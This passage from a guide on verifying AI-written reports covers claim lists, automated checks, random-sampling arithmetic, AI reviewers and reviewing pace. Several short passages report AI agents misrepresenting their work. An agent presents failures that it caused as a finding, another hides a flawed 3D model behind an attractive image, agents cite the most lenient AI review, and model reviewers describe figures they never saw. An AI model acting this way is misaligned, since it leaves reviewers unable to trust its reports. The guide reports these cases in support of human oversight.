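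The version history can show when reviewers approve sections without reading them properly. A 2,500-word section takes more than ten minutes to read, so someone who approves it 30 seconds after it arrives can't have read it all. A section that no longer matches the approved outline is another warning sign. Sections that are fine separately can also contradict each other, so someone should compare the main definitions and figures across the finished report.

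### List the claims and let software check what it can

Next, the reviewer can ask the model for a table listing each claim, its page, its source and the sentence in the source that supports it. The model may leave out some claims, so the reviewer can check the table by listing the claims on two pages by hand. If a page makes eight claims and the table contains only five of them, the table isn't complete enough to use.

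Software can then check the following:

- whether each cited work exists, by looking up its title and identifier in a database, as the Lancet audit did
- whether each quotation appears word for word in the source
- whether totals, percentages and currency conversions are correct
- whether a quantity has the same value everywhere it appears

These checks take little human time and are as thorough at the end of a document as at the start. But a real reference may not support the claim it is cited for. In the KPMG report, four of the five accurate citations did not support their claims.

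A spreadsheet or a short script is better for checking numbers than asking a language model to look for mistakes. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, planted 145 errors in 55 conference papers and had two models review them. Some of the errors changed a number in the abstract or introduction so that it contradicted the results, such as a 2.25-fold speed-up changed to 2.5-fold. Working from the text alone, Qwen2.5-VL found 1% of these contradictions and Pixtral-Large found 36%. Both are older open-weight models, and the best current ones would presumably do much better, but a script that lists every speed-up figure in the paper would put the two numbers next to each other every time.

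A reference that software can't find may contain a typing error or cite an obscure book. Several such references suggest that nobody opened the sources, and the reviewer should send the whole report back. Replacing only those references would remove the clearest warning sign and leave the errors that software can't detect.

### Read the passages behind the decision

Some errors survive every automatic check. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested models on its own staff's work. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token budget so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. The 22% figure was correct and would have matched the logs. To catch the mistake, a reader had to ask why so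 many runs had returned nothing.

Errors like this may become a larger share of the remaining errors. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* argues that the weaknesses of the newest models are no longer mainly simple errors or hallucinations, which makes them harder to describe. They are also harder to put on a checklist.

A person therefore has to read carefully the passages that would change a decision if they were wrong. The reviewer can find them by working backwards from the recommendation. If a report recommends closing a warehouse, the reviewer finds the savings estimate behind that advice, then the table it comes from, then the assumptions behind the table. In a 60-page report, these passages might come to four pages. The reviewer should read them first, while still fresh.

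The reviewer should also open the underlying files. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* describes a test in which GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a building, while its 3D model remained flawed. Only someone who opened the model could see the flaws. Similarly, a report may contain a convincing chart whose spreadsheet is incomplete or missing.

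Hard-to-follow prose is also a warning sign. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* describes two AI-written research papers that human reviewers rejected. One reviewer found the writing so dense and hedged that it was often unclear what the agents had done. Reviewers who can't restate a document's main finding after reading it twice should ask for a clearer version, because they can't verify a guess at its meaning.

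### Sample the remaining claims

For the rest of the report, the reviewer can check a random sample. The claims are already numbered in the list, so a spreadsheet can draw 60 of the 400. Choosing by eye doesn't work as well because people tend to pick claims that look interesting or easy to check.

The chance that the sample misses every wrong claim is easy to calculate. With 60 claims checked, 340 are left unchecked. A single wrong claim is among those with a chance of 340/400, or 85%. If there are two, the second must also be among the remaining 339 unchecked claims out of 399, so the chance of missing both is

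(340/400) × (339/399) = 72%

Each additional wrong claim adds another fraction of this kind.

| Wrong claims among 400 | Chance that a sample of 60 contains none of them |
|---|---|
| 1 | 85% |
| 2 | 72% |
| 5 | 44% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 4% |

A sample of 60 claims will therefore usually expose a careless document, but it will probably miss a single grave error. To have a 95% chance of including a particular wrong claim, the reviewer would have to check 380 of the 400, so the passages behind the decision need a full check.

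If the reviewer finds no errors in the sample, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the likely error rate in the whole report. When a share p of claims is wrong, the chance that n randomly chosen claims are all correct is about (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is roughly 3/n. So if 60 sampled claims are all correct, the reviewer can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3/60, or 5%, of all the claims are wrong, which still allows for nearly 20 errors in the report.

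The sample has to consist of separate claims, even though whole pages are more convenient to check, because errors tend to cluster. Suppose the 20 wrong claims are all on two pages where the model misread a source. A reviewer who checks nine of the 60 pages at random covers the same 15% of the report but has a 72% chance of missing all 20 errors. With 60 claims chosen at random from the whole report, that chance is 4%, wherever the errors are.

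These percentages also assume that the reviewer recognises every wrong claim they check. If they recognise only 54%, the rate in the last of the agent studies, the chance of finding none of 20 wrong claims rises from 4% to about 18%, and the limit from a clean sample rises from 5% to about 9%.

One wrong claim in the sample suggests about seven in the whole report, so correcting only that one would leave about six others in place. The reviewer should decide before starting how to respond to an error, such as by returning the report or checking another 60 claims, because it's tempting afterwards to call the error an exception. Swapping a difficult claim for an easier one biases the sample. If the reviewer can't access a source, the claim should count as unverified.

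### Highlighting likely errors

Some tools mark the passages that most need attention. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors* describes a field experiment at the consulting firm Accenture. The researchers gave business research professionals AI-written content with a tool that highlighted possible errors and omissions. They wanted to slow people down slightly so that they would think before accepting the text. Accuracy improved, and the task didn't take significantly longer.

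This is encouraging, especially because the tool covered omissions too. But "not significantly longer" still allows for a small increase in time, which the experiment could have missed. It is also unclear how much time highlights would add in a 60-page report, which could have dozens of them. InkSync's audit stage, which highlighted the AI-written text remaining in an email, caught only about half of the errors that reached it.

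Highlights could also make people less careful with unmarked text, which may look approved, like the ticked steps in the agent study's checklist. A reviewer can test for this by drawing the random sample from the whole list of claims, including those the tool left unmarked. If the reviewer finds errors among the unmarked claims, the highlights aren't reliable enough to guide the check.

### Using a second model as a reviewer

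Another AI seems an obvious choice to check the report, since it costs little and can read all 60 pages. The best recent measurements of how well this works come from code, where researchers can determine more reliably which work is wrong.

*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models in November. The models reviewed 90 patches (proposed changes to a program) that AI agents had written for Django, a tool for building websites. All 90 had passed a benchmark's ordinary tests, but 55 were wrong according to stricter tests and the researchers' own checks. The models could read the code and run their own tests. Each model reviewed every patch at three effort settings, which control how much work it does before it answers.

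| Model | Wrong patches accepted, low effort | Medium effort | High effort | Correct patches rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 67% | 47% | 45% | 6% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 60% | 49% | 6–9% |
| Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 64% | 51% | 6–20% |

More effort helped, but even the best setting accepted almost half of the wrong patches. If one patch in six is wrong before review, about one in 11 of those approved by Opus at high effort will still be wrong. That is a useful improvement for 12 cents a review, but not enough to assume that an approved patch is safe.

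The models' true results may be somewhat better. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the original request may not have required the behaviour that the stricter test checked, so the models could have been right to accept some of them. The models accepted wrong patches less often when the request clearly required that behaviour, but there were only six such patches.

The type of answer matters as well. Suppose a reviewer as good as Opus at medium effort examined the 400 claims, of which four were wrong. It would flag about two of the wrong ones and 23 correct ones. At two minutes each, a person would need 50 minutes to go through the flags. This is far better than checking 25 claims at random, which would find a wrong one only about a quarter of the time. But the two wrong claims it didn't flag would still be in the report. So flags are worth following up, while an approval shouldn't replace any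 of the other checks. (Code isn't prose, so these rates are only an illustration.)

Results for research papers are weaker, though they come from older models. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) planted 713 errors in machine-learning papers, each undermining a central claim. Five models then ranked the passages most likely to contain an error. GPT-5 did best, placing the planted error among its top three passages 19% of the time and among its top ten 39%.

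The instructions given to a model affect how many errors it finds. Alharbi's models found 12% of the planted errors when asked for an ordinary review and 22% when told to cross-check numbers and figures. Xi and colleagues cite an earlier study in which GPT-4 was better at finding flaws when asked for errors than when asked to "review the paper". A reviewer should therefore ask a model to look for specific problems, such as claims the cited source doesn't support, and to return a ranked list with the evidence for each.

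Overall verdicts from AI models are less useful. In Alharbi's study, human reviewers gave the weakest group of papers an average of 3.4 out of 10, while the models gave every group at least 7. The Decoder reports that in the freelance test, an AI judge scored GPT-5.5's work almost three times too high, although it ranked the models correctly.

An AI review can also be superficial. In Shen and colleagues' study, one of the Claude models accepted the patch every time it skipped its reasoning stage. Some of those patches were correct, but an immediate approval is weak evidence that the model looked for problems. Alharbi found that half of the reviews written without access to a paper's figures described those figures anyway. If an AI review mentions a chart that the AI never received, the rest of the review deserves little trust.

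The sender of a report may also choose the most favourable AI review. The agents in R&D World's article put their drafts through several AI review tools, which flagged many of the problems that human reviewers later found. But the agents gave too much weight to the most lenient tool and cited it in their final reports. A reader who receives a report with an AI review attached could ask which other tools the sender tried.

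### Shared blind spots

If two reviewers each miss 47% of errors and their misses are independent, about 22% of errors get past both. That share stays at 47% if they both miss the same errors.

Models from one company seem close to the second case. Shen and colleagues had Opus review 20 patches again at high effort, and its verdict never changed, though with only 20 repeats the real rate of change could still be as high as 16%. They had dropped three other patches from the main test by mistake, and later gave them to all three models at all three effort settings. Two of the three patches were wrong, and every model accepted both at every setting, so nine approvals of each were worth no more than one.

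A model may have particular trouble checking its own work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that in Epoch's November tests, models preferred their own output to better human work. This could happen without favouritism, because a model that misread a source while writing may misread it again while reviewing.

Memorized training data can also mislead a model. Many of the Django fixes were public before the Claude models were trained, and Opus could often reproduce them from memory. Reviews in which that memory was decisive accepted 71% of wrong patches, compared with 46% for other reviews. This doesn't prove that memory was the cause, since those patches may have been harder. But a model checking a report on a familiar topic could make a similar mistake by relying on memory instead of the source.

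It therefore makes sense to have another company's model review the report, and to give it the sources without the original model's explanation. In Alharbi's study, Pixtral-Large found about two-thirds of the invalid statistical claims and Qwen2.5-VL found 28% or less, so their weaknesses differed somewhat. But with ordinary instructions, neither found any of the errors that reversed a trend, such as a claim that accuracy falls with depth when the tables show it rising. Different companies train their models on much of the same text and in similar ways, so the models probably all share some blind spots. A person can check the source directly without relying on any model's interpretation.

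### How fast a person should go

A person reading at average speed gets through about 43 pages of the report in an hour, but verifying takes much longer. A page has six or seven claims, so at two minutes per claim, reading and verifying a page takes about 15 minutes, or four pages an hour. At five minutes per claim, the rate falls below two pages an hour. Even at the faster rate, all 60 pages would take about 15 hours, so anyone who says they verified them in an afternoon almost certainly didn't check every claim.

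NASA has studied pace in its software inspections, in which a team goes through a document together and records the defects. In *Interim Report on Heuristics about Inspection Parameters*, Shull and Seaman (2008) collected data on inspections of requirements, designs, test plans and code. They compared inspections that stayed within NASA's recommended range of pages per hour with those that didn't.

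| Inspections | Average defects found, within the recommended pace | Outside it |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 and earlier | 15.6 | 7.4 |
| 1995 and later | 4.4 | 4.1 |
| All 627 | 13.8 | 6.5 |

The inspections within the recommended range also found more defects per page, but they took more effort and found fewer defects per hour of work. So keeping to that pace seems to improve the result but not efficiency.

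The data from 1995 onwards show no clear benefit, though only 23 of those inspections kept to the range. Teams that followed the guideline may also have been more careful in other ways. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of rushing, because the inspections outside the range include any that were too slow as well as those that were too fast. NASA's results support slowing down for important pages, but there is no reason to apply its page rates directly to a business report. Counting the claims on a page gives a better estimate of how long the page will take to check.

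### A plan for 60 pages and three hours

Suppose the reviewer has three hours for the 60-page report, and the automatic checks and AI review have already run. The model has supplied a list of claims with the page and supporting sentence in each source, which cuts the average check from five minutes to two. The reviewer still has to find each sentence in the source, since the model may have invented or trimmed it.

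| Minutes | Work | Send the report back if |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | List what the report must cover, then compare the list with its headings | An essential topic is missing |
| 15 | Go through the results of the automatic checks | Several references don't exist |
| 60 | Read the four pages behind the recommendation and verify their 27 claims | The recommendation depends on a wrong claim |
| 60 | Verify 30 random claims from the other 56 pages | Any of them contains a serious error |
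| 20 | Follow up the ten most serious flags from another company's model | Any of them reveals a serious error |
| 15 | Deal with loose ends and write the sign-off | An important question has no answer |

The quickest checks come first because they can end the review within half an hour. Whether three hours is enough depends on how much harm a missed error would do, as in Lijo's formula for checking time.

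The sample is smaller than in the earlier example because 60 checks would take two hours. If all 30 sampled claims are correct, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 10% on the error rate, so up to about 37 of the 373 claims outside the four main pages could still be wrong. If 20 of the 373 are wrong, the sample misses all of them about 18% of the time. Without the supporting sentences, each check would take five minutes, so the same hour would cover 12 claims and give a limit of about 25%, which is hardly worth reporting.

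The plan leaves most of the report unread. Reading all of it would take nearly half the hour without checking any sources. A reviewer who knows the subject very well might reasonably read everything instead of a sample, because they can spot omissions and implausible figures without opening a source. For anyone else, the sample is probably a better use of the time.

If nothing turns up, an honest sign-off might read:

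> The reviewer spent three hours on this 60-page report. Software found a record of every cited work and confirmed the totals in the tables. The reviewer read pages 3, 17, 18 and 41, which support the recommendation, and traced all 27 claims there to their sources. The reviewer also checked 30 of the other 373 claims, chosen at random, and ten more that an AI reviewer had flagged, and found no errors. Nobody has checked the remaining 333 claims against their sources. The random sample can't rule out errors in up to one in ten of the claims outside those four pages.

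A colleague who wants to quote a market forecast from page 52 can see from the longer note that they should check it first. The shorter "Reviewed and verified" would be false for most of the report.
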